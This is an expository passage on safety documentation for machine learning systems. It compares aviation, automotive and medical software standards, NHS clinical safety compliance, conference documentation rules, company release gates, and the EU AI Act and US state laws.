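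Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also argue that people could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth the cost, and that nobody has answered this for most of them. This is a fair objection to singling out safety cases, but it gives a practitioner no reason to spend months on one.

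In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from it badly. The question is reasonable, but he offered no evidence that they don't.

A more practical answer is to give somebody the job of proving the argument wrong. AMLAS does this by having separate people collect test data that might make the model fail. That should reduce the bias if those people have the time and authority to do it properly.

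### Which documents and uses the arguments cover

The argument about fit is strongest for a hazard analysis of a general-purpose model, and much weaker elsewhere:

| Document | Model with one known use, such as the sign classifier | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or model card | Fits | Fits facts about data and tests, but nobody could list every unsuitable use |
| FMEA | Fits, especially where the team can measure how often failures occur | Fits the preparation of data or a particular product |
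| STPA | Fits | Fits a particular product or the work of the developer's own teams |
| Safety case | Fits | Fits a limited claim, such as that the model lacks one dangerous ability |

A practitioner can write down who labelled the photographs in a dataset without knowing every future use or scoring any failure. The gaps that researchers have measured on Hugging Face are in descriptive documents like this, so poor fit can't justify most of them. It also doesn't excuse a company that puts a general-purpose model into a medical product, since the company knows what the product is for.

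No kind of safety documentation has a proven benefit, but whether that justifies skipping a document depends on how long it takes to write and how much harm the system could do. A basic model card that takes 40 minutes needs to help only a few people to be worth writing. A prototype that nobody else will use probably doesn't need one. A company would also be right to ask for better evidence before making everyone answer 51 questions about every internal dataset.

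It would be a poor reason to skip a hazard analysis for a car, because the team would then discover some of the hazards only after the car was in use. Rismani and colleagues write that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. They also note that its successful adoption in fields such as medical devices and cars came with changes in regulation and in how companies worked, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the analyses.

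The Nimrod accident is mainly a warning about safety cases, because people write them to persuade, whereas hazard analysts start by asking what could go wrong. Leveson's work on STPA shows that someone can distrust safety cases and still want a systematic search for hazards. Still, a team can reduce any form to box-ticking, and a model card full of standard disclaimers is a small example.

Even at its strongest, this argument only justifies skipping a document to do something more useful for safety. A practitioner working on a sign-recognition model could reasonably defend skipping the safety case to photograph signs against a low sun, but not to start on the next version of the model.

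## How parts of software engineering took up safety standards

People who want practitioners to document their models sometimes hold up software engineering as the field that learned to do it, but most of software engineering never did. Safety standards took hold in software for aircraft, railways, cars, medical devices and nuclear plants, while the developers of web shops, games and office programs carried on without them. It is fairer to compare a model with conventional software that could do similar damage:

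| Machine learning system | Fair comparison | Usual safety documentation for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model that recommends films | Web application | None |
| Sign classifier | Software that controls a car's brakes | Hazard analysis, requirements, test records and a safety case |
| Model that suggests drug doses | Software in a drug pump | Risk analysis and, in the United States, an assurance case |
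| Model that finds the runway for an autopilot | Flight software | Plans, requirements, reviews and test records |

Compared with other software, a film recommender without a hazard analysis is typical, but a sign classifier without one is unusual. Programmers with much the same training document flight software in great detail and online shops hardly at all, which is evidence against the idea that programmers simply won't write documents.

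### Aircraft

In the late 1970s, cockpits began to change from dials and mechanical linkages to digital systems. Rapita Systems' *The Evolution of DO 178 and ED-12 Standards* (2026) attributes the first standard for aircraft software to this change rather than to a particular crash. Two non-profits, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published the standard in 1982. The American version is called DO-178.

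Aviation's early software standards were hard to follow, according to *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, a Boeing presentation (Elliott, 2011). The first version of DO-178, from 1982, set no specific objectives, and companies couldn't tell which documents the authorities wanted to see. The second version, DO-178A, set much stricter requirements in 1985, but by then many companies were new to aircraft software and didn't know how to meet them. Entire projects failed because the company and the certification authority had different ideas of what was necessary, and the authorities' views also differed by region.

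The third version, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite that took from 1989 to December 1992. It came over twelve years after the first committee meeting and lasted for almost two decades. Model cards turned eight in 2026, the age at which DO-178 was in the middle of its rewrite. But companies couldn't give up on DO-178 when it was confusing, because they still needed approval for their aircraft.

DO-178B made the amount of work depend on the worst thing that faulty software could do to the aircraft. The examples are mostly Elliott's:

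| Level | Worst effect | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | The fuel system stops delivering fuel and the engines fail |
| B | Hazardous | The crew struggles to fly the aircraft, and some passengers suffer serious or fatal injuries |
| C | Major | Fire-suppression gas enters the cabin although there is no fire |
| D | Minor | A navigation database fails and the aircraft has to change its route |
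| E | None | No effect on safety or the crew's workload |

Level A has the most rigorous objectives and level E has none (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). A model that recommends films on seat-back screens would probably be level E, so even in aviation nobody would have to write safety documents for it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) makes the company seeking approval responsible for carrying out the planned work and producing the evidence. The company submits certain documents to the certification office and must show it the rest on request. Johnson's *Software Development* presents practitioners' complaints about how much this involves. Every document, review, analysis and test needs evidence that somebody checked it, usually a checklist that the company keeps.

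The standard is legally optional. The FAA calls the current version, DO-178C, "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the law. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) allows a company to choose another method if it provides equivalent software safety and the agency approves it. A company that dislikes DO-178C therefore has to invent an alternative and persuade the regulator to accept it, which presumably makes following the standard look easier.

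The circular also addresses a problem practitioners have with retraining. A company that changes approved software doesn't have to start again, but analyses what the change affects and decides how much of the checking it must repeat. Old approvals also remain useful. For example, software that met the second-highest level of the 1985 version is still accepted for levels B, C and D, but not for A.

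People in aviation write extensive safety documentation, but the field is a poor example of the use of assurance cases. The aviation standard DO-178C leaves its argument for safety implicit, although Yu and colleagues list it among the standards that endorse assurance cases. Holloway and Graydon, at NASA, had to reconstruct the argument in a 191-page report. They found it difficult to tell why the required evidence should justify the conclusions, and they found that the argument depends on a safety process outside the standard to get the requirements right.

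British industries adopted safety cases. According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, these began in the nuclear industry and spread to petrochemicals, the military and the railways.

### Cars

The car industry adapted its safety standard from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000, mostly with industrial plants in mind. As carmakers gave electronics more control over brakes, steering and engines, they wanted a version that suited mass production and long supply chains. That version, ISO 26262, came out in 2011 for passenger cars, and a second edition in 2018 added lorries, buses and motorcycles.

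In the car industry, most of the pressure to follow ISO 26262 comes from customers rather than from a regulator like the FAA in aviation. Carmakers write the standard into their contracts, so a supplier of brake electronics that can't produce the documents may lose the order. The supplier documents its own part, and the carmaker has to make the safety case for the whole car. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal rule requires ISO 26262. European authorities approve each type of car before sale, but under United Nations vehicle regulations, which are separate from the standard.

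The car industry's version of IEC 61508 came more than a decade after the general standard, though some suppliers had used IEC 61508 in the meantime. This is encouraging for machine learning, because an industry adopted a demanding standard without a law that named it. But carmakers had unusually strong reasons to want their suppliers to follow it. They can face a recall or a lawsuit over a part they didn't make, and a manufacturer that ignored its own industry's standard would be in a weak position in court.

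ISO 26262 also covers more of the safety engineer's work than DO-178C does. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* points out that ISO 26262 includes a process for assessing hazards and risks, while DO-178C mostly concerns whether software meets its requirements. Even so, ISO 26262 applies only to failures of the electronic parts a car already has. It does not cover the decision whether to fit electronic stability control, which may matter more for safety.

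### Medical devices

The best-known software accidents in medicine involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, killing at least three of them. Earlier models had hardware locks that stopped the beam when the settings were wrong, but the designers of the Therac-25 relied more on software to do this.

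Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993. In one error, the machine could miss a correction to the treatment settings if the operator made it within about eight seconds. In another, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a safety check. A tester could easily run the machine many times without triggering either error.

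The manufacturer of the Therac-25 had written a hazard analysis, a 1983 fault tree that left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of one in a hundred billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for this number. The case therefore illustrates the danger of a wrong main assumption that nobody outside the company has to examine better than it illustrates the danger of having no safety documents.

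The international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, came out in 2006, almost 20 years after the last overdose. By then the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had begun to issue its own guidance on software. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to sort their software into three classes by the harm it could do, and to document the more dangerous classes in more detail. Regulators enforce the standard indirectly, by accepting compliance as evidence when they decide whether to allow a device onto the market, so most manufacturers follow it.

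The FDA went further with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or nutrients into a patient's body. From 2005 to 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of problems with them, including deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. In 2010 it proposed guidance that manufacturers should include an assurance case when they apply to sell a new pump, and it finalized the guidance in 2014.

This is probably the closest precedent for asking the makers of a machine learning product for an argument as well as test results. The guidance also went from draft to final fairly quickly, in four years. But the FDA was dealing with one familiar type of device, had thousands of reports about what went wrong, and could hold up a manufacturer's application.

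### A duty that most hospitals did not meet

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has had safety standards for its software since 2009. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organizations that use their products. Both require the organization to look for ways the software could harm patients, reduce the risks, and write a safety case report. A manufacturer can use one report for all its customers, but each hospital needs its own, because the same program can be dangerous in one ward and harmless in another. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with some extra training, is responsible for the work.

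Few organizations seem to do it. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations in early 2025. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 said how many systems they used, for a total of 14,747. A program that ten hospitals use counts ten times. The organizations that gave details had these reports on record:

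| Safety case reports | Share of systems in use |
|---|---|
| From both the manufacturer and the NHS organization | 17.3% |
| From the manufacturer only | 8.7% |
| From the NHS organization only | 4.6% |
| None | 70.1% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organization answered every question.)

The average organization had both reports for 34.7% of its systems, twice the overall share, so the organizations with the most systems tended to have the worst coverage. Thirteen organizations reported full compliance, but eight of them were regional planning boards, which typically use only a handful of systems. The largest number of systems in a fully compliant hospital trust was 50.

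Individual replies show how uneven the records are. CLCH's *FOI/25/360*, from a community health trust in London, records both reports for 32 of 48 systems. DBTH (2025), from a hospital trust in Doncaster, gives a total of 30 systems but no figure for the reports, because the trust held no validated data.

The 70.1% may exaggerate the danger. The request, copied in DBTH's reply, covered any hardware or software product, including clerical ones. Later official guidance limits the standards to technology that influences patients' care in real time or near real time. Some of the missing reports may therefore be for software that a hospital reasonably thought was exempt. But several organizations probably undercounted their systems. One thought that only its five main patient record systems were covered, and the totals for hospital trusts ranged from 3 to 1,115.

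The duty was also weak, because organizations only have to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, as NHS England explains in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Oskrochi and colleagues nevertheless call the standards a legal requirement, as does NHS England's own guidance for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a binding duty, including on software suppliers, but only through future versions of the standards.

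The NHS has no central system for monitoring compliance, and hospitals often failed to ask their suppliers for the manufacturer's report. One organization replied that it didn't request the report when buying software because suppliers "should provide this by default", and that it kept no record of whether they did. Another began its safety process in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades, so its older software had no reports.

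The people responsible for this work had little time for it. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a press release from August 2026, describes a second analysis by the same researchers, which found that hospital and other care trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The average trust in the first study used 107 systems, so each full-time officer would have had to cover about 80. Even this overstates the time available, because most officers had other duties. Eleven organizations gave the job to a senior leader such as the chief nurse.

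The researchers blame poor understanding of the standards, weak oversight, ineffective processes and the treatment of the safety officer's job as a sideline. Their evidence comes from short written comments, so it can't show how much each cause matters. Hospitals are also short of money, which alone could explain much of the problem.

The missing reports do not prove that patients came to harm. Oskrochi and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the existing reports, though they mention some that organizations had copied from elsewhere or failed to update. But errors in health software can go unnoticed for years. An error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator for the risk of heart disease, went undiscovered from 2009 to 2016 and affected up to 270,000 people.

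Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that the chair of the safety officers' council found the results alarming but not surprising. Participants in NHS England's focus groups all wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and they repeatedly called for better tracking and clearer consequences. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

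### What made the standards stick

The industries that took up safety standards had several things in common, any of which could have caused the uptake. There are too few industries to separate these possible causes properly. The NHS is a useful comparison because it had a published standard, an official duty and trained staff, but few reports.

**Approval before sale** is the most obvious thing the NHS lacked. A hospital could start using a program without showing a safety case to anyone outside. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a standard might work mainly by giving certifiers leverage. A certifier who can refuse approval can insist on a safer design or better practices, even if the standard is flawed. This would explain how DO-178 survived two unsatisfactory versions. Machine learning models need this kind of approval when they are part of an aircraft or a medical device, and in some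 countries a car. Anyone can put a model on Hugging Face or in an online shop without approval, although general AI laws are starting to impose duties on some developers.

Investigated accidents probably matter less than people assume. The aviation industry wrote its software standard without waiting for an accident, and the medical device industry took two decades to respond to the Therac-25 accidents with an international standard. Accidents also have little effect unless somebody can trace them to the software, as can happen with self-driving cars. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, US accident investigators named the company's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing cause. But if a model that screens job applicants is unfair, the harm is spread over thousands of people who don't know about each other, and no accident investigator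 examines it.

The companies behind the SMIRK pedestrian detector were wary of a safety case because of liability, but in an industry with an established standard, a company may face more legal risk without the documents than with them. Oskrochi and colleagues expect that injured patients could use a missing safety case as evidence that a hospital had been reckless, but this prospect hasn't been enough to make hospitals write safety cases. A carmaker faces the same kind of liability for its sign classifier as for its brakes, while a developer who gives a model away with a disclaimer faces much less legal risk.

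The car industry adopted safety standards because customers demanded evidence. Such customers exist in machine learning too, since companies that sell models mainly to other businesses disclose more than the rest. But NHS hospitals are also business customers, and many of them bought software without asking for the report. Customers who will have to answer for a product's failures are probably more likely to ask than those who only want it quickly.

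Independent assessors give a document's author reason to expect awkward questions. In aviation, the aviation authority does the assessment itself. An outsider who examined the Therac-25 fault tree might well have asked where its probability of one in a hundred billion came from. In machine learning, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but it did so with the company's cooperation and couldn't stop a release. The developer of an ordinary model on Hugging Face has no assessor.

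**A separate safety profession** existed long before the software standards did. Rismani and colleagues trace it to the Second World War, when the armed forces realized that many accidents resulted from avoidable design flaws. When DO-178 arrived, aircraft companies already employed people to think about such flaws. NHS safety officers typically get 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online, and have to challenge senior managers during purchases. Carmakers and the largest AI developers employ safety specialists, but most other practitioners don't work with one. The profession may partly result from the other causes, though, because companies have a reason to hire specialists when they need someone's approval.

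The power to refuse approval looks like the strongest of these causes, though the car industry shows that pressure from customers with enough at stake can partly replace it. Both create consequences for companies that don't write the documents. This fits the incentive explanation better than the idea that software developers first needed a different culture. The early trouble with DO-178A also shows that incentives aren't enough if companies don't know what to write.

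Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence that DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 makes products safer, although aviation software has an excellent safety record. Careful companies may simply be good at both following standards and building safe software. Several participants in a workshop they organized in 2014 thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards.

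### Bringing learned models into these industries

Practitioners who join one of these industries face the same pressure to write documents, but for years they had no suitable standard to follow. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) described the problem for aviation. Engineers normally write requirements, turn them into a design that other people can understand, and trace the code back to the requirements. But a neural network has millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can say which of them make it recognize a runway, so a team could document everything it did and still be unable to meet the existing rules.

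Medical regulators have mostly adapted their existing system. The FDA treats a model in a medical device as part of the device, and in December 2024 it finalized guidance on updating such models. A manufacturer can describe in advance which changes it plans to make, how it will test them and what effect they could have. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can retrain the model within those limits without a new application. This addresses one of the main complaints about documenting machine learning, that every new version makes the documents obsolete.

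Car safety standards have changed in two steps. ISO 26262 deals with parts that malfunction, but a sign classifier can misread a speed limit while every part works as designed. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the model, data quality, and monitoring after sale, and it requires the developer to provide an argument that the result is safe. For the sign team, it connects the photographs and labels to the safety case for the car.

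The "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO has to review a PAS after three years, so a decision on this one is due by the end of 2027. It came out 13 years after ISO 26262, and it is too early to tell whether it will lead suppliers' data teams to write better documents.

Aviation has been more cautious. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. A joint committee of companies, authorities and universities has been preparing the standard since 2019. The first vote ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second vote for March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

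The draft treats the model and the data processing it needs as one component. Engineers can use the existing standards outside this component, but inside it they follow new objectives for data and training, with more evidence required for more dangerous uses. They still have to assess hazards for the whole system, and this assessment determines how strict the objectives are.

The first edition will have a narrow scope:

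- It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before anyone uses them.
- It leaves out information security and the way people work with the system.
- It applies only up to level C, so developers can't use it for the two most dangerous levels.

The presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. This is reasonable only if the hazard assessment produces the right thresholds.

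A second edition should cover more techniques, including models that learn by trial and error, and EUROCAE planned to publish a preliminary analysis of those in June 2027. The European regulator, EASA, is working on its own rules at the same time. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA published a first proposal in November 2025, took comments until March 2026 and was still preparing its replies in September. The first proposal contains general requirements for systems that assist people or work with them. A second will apply those requirements to particular areas of aviation.

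EASA has also started to consider more independent systems. Its June 2026 concept paper covers what it calls advanced automation, where the person responsible may be somewhere else or not present at all. The draft standard has a much narrower scope. A company that wants to use a neural network where a mistake could bring down an aircraft would have to develop its own method of showing that the network is safe, and convince the regulator case by case.

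## What happens when documentation is required

Aircraft companies struggled on with a confusing software standard because an authority could refuse them approval. Since 2020, some people who build machine learning models have also had to write documents, for three kinds of reason:

| Source of the requirement | Who has to write | Who checks | Cost of not writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conference or journal | Researchers who want to publish there | Volunteer reviewers and software | Rejection |
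| A company's release gate | Staff who want to launch a product | Colleagues | A delayed launch |
| A law | The companies it covers | The company itself, a regulator or an auditor | Fines or a ban on sales |

Conferences provide most of the evidence on whether the quality of documentation rises with its quantity, because they publish the results and have changed their rules from year to year.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

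In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a section on the broader impact of the research, including possible harm to society. The statement concerns research rather than a finished system, but it addresses many of the same issues as the ethics section of a model card. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organizers asked reviewers to check that the statement was adequate, but said they would not reject a paper for its statement alone. Researchers could write that the question didn't apply if their paper was very theoretical.

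A year later, NeurIPS made the statement optional and introduced a checklist, which asked whether the authors had discussed negative impacts. This created a natural experiment, with the same conference in two successive years. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the first year, and Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, the second:

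| | 2020, required | 2021, optional |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a statement | 1,713 of 1,898 (90%) | 768 of 2,334 (33%) |
| Median length | 138 words | 113 words (those in the main text) |

The two groups counted differently. Ashurst and colleagues decided by hand which of the shortest statements were real attempts, while Liu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "societal impact". But Liu and colleagues also read a dozen papers that their search had passed over and found no statements in them, so the method can't explain most of the gap. The requirement apparently made statements almost three times as common.

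Requiring broader impact statements didn't obviously make them worse. NeurIPS required them in 2020, and the statements that authors chose to write in 2021 were slightly shorter. In both years, a typical statement was a single paragraph. NeurIPS had given authors an example with 191 words, and the average statement in 2020 had 169, so many authors may have taken the example as a guide to how much to write.

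The statements were often thin in both years. In 2020, words for benefits outnumbered words for harms. In 2021, NeurIPS asked specifically about harms, but 36% of the 231 statements Liu and colleagues read still discussed benefits. Only 11% suggested a way to reduce a harm, and only five statements described one the authors had put into practice. Some authors attributed the danger to something outside their own work, such as malicious users.

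Some authors did more than they had to. Three quarters of the theoretical papers in 2020 included a real statement, although their authors could have opted out in one sentence. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that a requirement can prompt reflection, though OpenAI might have written a long statement without one.

Few practitioners have to follow conference rules. Of the 1,898 papers in 2020, 61% had only academic authors and 6% had only company authors. A data scientist who builds models for an insurer and never publishes would not have had to write a statement.

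### What a specific question can change

Under the 2021 checklist, authors who had hired people online to label data or judge a model's output also had to say whether they had reported the hourly wage and, where applicable, described risks to participants and linked to approval from an ethics board. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) checked the papers that used such workers and were accepted at NeurIPS or at ICLR, another leading conference. ICLR introduced a code of ethics in 2021 that asked authors to report ethics approval but didn't mention pay.

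| Papers that reported | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2021 | ICLR 2020 | ICLR 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 12% (4 of 34) | 54% (26 of 48) | 13% (3 of 23) | 13% (5 of 40) |
| Ethics board review | 18% (6 of 34) | 19% (9 of 48) | 9% (2 of 23) | 3% (1 of 40) |

Reports of payment rose sharply where a checklist included a question about it and stayed level where there was no such question. The numbers are small, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a large change in one year.

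Ethics review is more puzzling, since the NeurIPS checklist included a question about that too. Timing is one likely reason, because authors can look up the wage on the day of the deadline but have to get ethics approval before the study begins. Many may also have thought that paying people to label pictures didn't count as research on human subjects.

When documentation is required only at the end of a project, the author can therefore record facts they already know, but can't make up for work that nobody did. The team behind the sign classifier could still state on the last day who had labelled its photographs, but it was too late to photograph signs in snow.

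### Rules for datasets

NeurIPS has gradually tightened its rules for papers that present a dataset. When the datasets track began in 2021, it encouraged authors to use datasheets or similar forms. In 2024 it encouraged them to supply a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format, and in 2025 it required it. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) explain in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that many authors had found Croissant burdensome at first, but that sites such as Hugging Face could now generate the file for them.

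Generating the files automatically made the 2025 rule easy to obey but limited what it achieved. *CroissantMiner* (2026) points out that the generated files cover only what software can infer from the data, such as its structure, and leave out where the data came from, its intended use and its known biases. An author could therefore satisfy the rule without providing any of the information a safety engineer would most want.

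The 2026 rules are meant to fill this gap. Authors must now add responsible AI metadata, as described in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026). The NeurIPS hosting guidelines (2026) list the fields, which include limitations, biases, personal information, valid uses, social impact and how people collected and labelled the data. For the sign photographs, "no snow" would go under limitations.

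Software checks that the file is valid and sufficiently complete, and reviewers check that the information is there. The conference may reject a paper without this documentation. But a team that had never looked for wrong labels could still pass by describing its quality control in one confident sentence.

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, had already warned that conferences enforced such rules unevenly, that authors could give vague answers, and that reviewers often lacked the time, tools or guidance to interpret them. Winata and colleagues were arguing for their own scoring system, but their criticism fits the 2026 rules, which make a missing answer easier to spot than a poor one.

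Scientific journals offer a larger sample. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, used a language model to search 4,041 papers from two journals that specialize in describing datasets. They are the researchers who found that NeurIPS authors mention the limits of their data far more often than scientists elsewhere do. Their main explanation is that authors write what the submission guidelines ask for:

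| Topic | Journals | NeurIPS datasets track |
|---|---|---|
| How the authors collected the data | 97.4% | Not reported |
| Recommended uses | 97.2% | Not reported |
| Maintenance plans | 0.4% | 53.9% |
| Who collected the data | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Who labelled the data | 3.6% | 2.2% |

The journals explicitly ask about the first two topics in their guidelines. NeurIPS encouraged authors to use forms with questions about maintenance, and over half of the papers covered it.

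In *Scientific Data*, 12.4% of papers mentioned limits on how far the data generalizes, compared with 0.7% in *Data in Brief*. Most of the remarks in *Scientific Data* appeared in the journal's "Usage Notes" section. Having an obvious place for a warning may encourage authors to write one, though the two journals could also attract different authors.

The last two rows don't fit the explanation well. The recommended forms include questions about the people who made a dataset, yet almost nobody at NeurIPS described those people. Authors may not have kept that information or may have thought it irrelevant.

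### Company release gates

A release gate is a company rule that a product can't launch until its team has written certain documents and someone has approved them. Under Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, teams must complete an impact assessment early in a system's development. Some companies in Chang and Custis's interviews also required documents before a launch review. By contrast, optional help, such as Google's free toolkit, led to hardly any published model cards.

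It is much harder to tell whether gates improve the documents, because companies rarely publish their internal reviews and nobody seems to have compared similar teams with and without a gate. An internal reviewer may know the product well enough to ask good questions, but also shares the company's interest in launching on time.

More information is available about the largest developers. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, found that the number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025. It also describes a case where a release gate seems to have changed a decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind couldn't rule out from their own tests that new models might help someone build a biological weapon, so they released the models with stronger security, limits on use and live monitoring. Safety documentation is supposed to have this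 kind of effect, though the account comes from the companies themselves.

But a company that sets its own rule can also decide when it applies. Three releases in 2025 drew criticism because the public document was late or missing:

| Model | Release | Public safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March, labelled experimental | Model card on 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card; OpenAI said the model wasn't at the frontier |
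| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Model card on 20 August |

A company that publishes a model card late may still have run its safety tests. Google may have finished an internal report before the release and taken three weeks to prepare a public version. But outsiders couldn't tell, and people were using Gemini and Grok in the meantime. The word "experimental" and the argument about the frontier also show how a company can satisfy the wording of its own policy without publishing anything on release day.

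### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed documentation duties. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, including:

- the system's purpose, design and main choices, with the reasons for them
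- the training data, with its origin, selection, labelling and cleaning, for which the annex even uses the word "datasheets"
- the tests and their results, with signed and dated reports
- the system's foreseeable risks and how the provider manages them
- changes over the system's lifetime and a plan for monitoring it in use.

The technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems combines most of a datasheet and a model card with some of the content of a hazard analysis. The provider must keep it for ten years. Breaking the Act's rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

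These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. It is therefore too early to judge the documents these duties will produce.

For many high-risk uses, the provider will check its own compliance. It must show the documents to an authority that asks for them, but doesn't need approval first. An outside body is involved mainly where product law already requires one, as for many medical devices. The sign classifier falls outside most of the Act because cars have their own approval system. The EU is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when it updates the rules for that system.

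Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must document the model's design, training, data, computing power and energy use for the authorities, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and reduce those risks.

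An official code of practice goes further for these powerful models. Developers can sign it to show that they comply, and those who sign must send the EU's AI Office a report, close to a safety case, that explains why they consider the risks acceptable.

These rules have little effect on most people who upload models to Hugging Face. The Act exempts many free, open-source models from the first two documentation duties, unless they are among the most powerful. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who adapts another developer's model normally takes on the duties only if the adaptation used more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

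Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers:

| Law | What developers must write or do | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
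| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its full duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and RAISE has the same revenue threshold. The state laws therefore bind a few large companies. They don't require most practitioners, including the maker of the sign classifier and the data scientist at the insurer, to write anything.

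For the companies it covers, the California law deals with two weaknesses of voluntary release gates. They must publish the report before or with the model, so a card that came out three weeks later would break the law if the model was above the threshold. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it doesn't require that the state approve a model or that an auditor examine the evidence, so someone would have to discover a false statement in some other way.

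### Box-ticking and independent checks

Critics of such rules usually object that people who have to fill in a form will do the minimum, and conferences have plenty of examples. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, requires an impact statement but also provides a stock one, to the effect that there are many possible consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper about AI agents that create their own tools, contains the template's instructions under its "Impact Statement" heading, including the offer of the stock sentence.

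Authors at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, must also fill in a checklist. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the checklists of 3,214 papers from 2025. In the main track, about 45% of the explanations for answering "no" were blank or had ten words or fewer. In 15.5% of the checklists, authors said that a whole group of questions didn't apply and then answered "yes" to one of them. For example, they might say that no people took part in the study but that an ethics board had approved it.

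Word counts are a rough test, because a short answer like "we used only public data" can be a good explanation. The contradictions are harder to excuse. Authors also apparently knew that EMNLP would publish their answers, so publicity alone didn't make them careful.

Supporters of mandatory documentation reply that independent checking can prevent this. NeurIPS tried it in 2021 with 105 ethics reviewers, who examined papers that the ordinary reviewers had flagged. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference made its acceptance of eight papers conditional on specific changes, and eventually accepted all eight after their authors responded. It rejected one other paper because the authors couldn't have fixed the problem in time.

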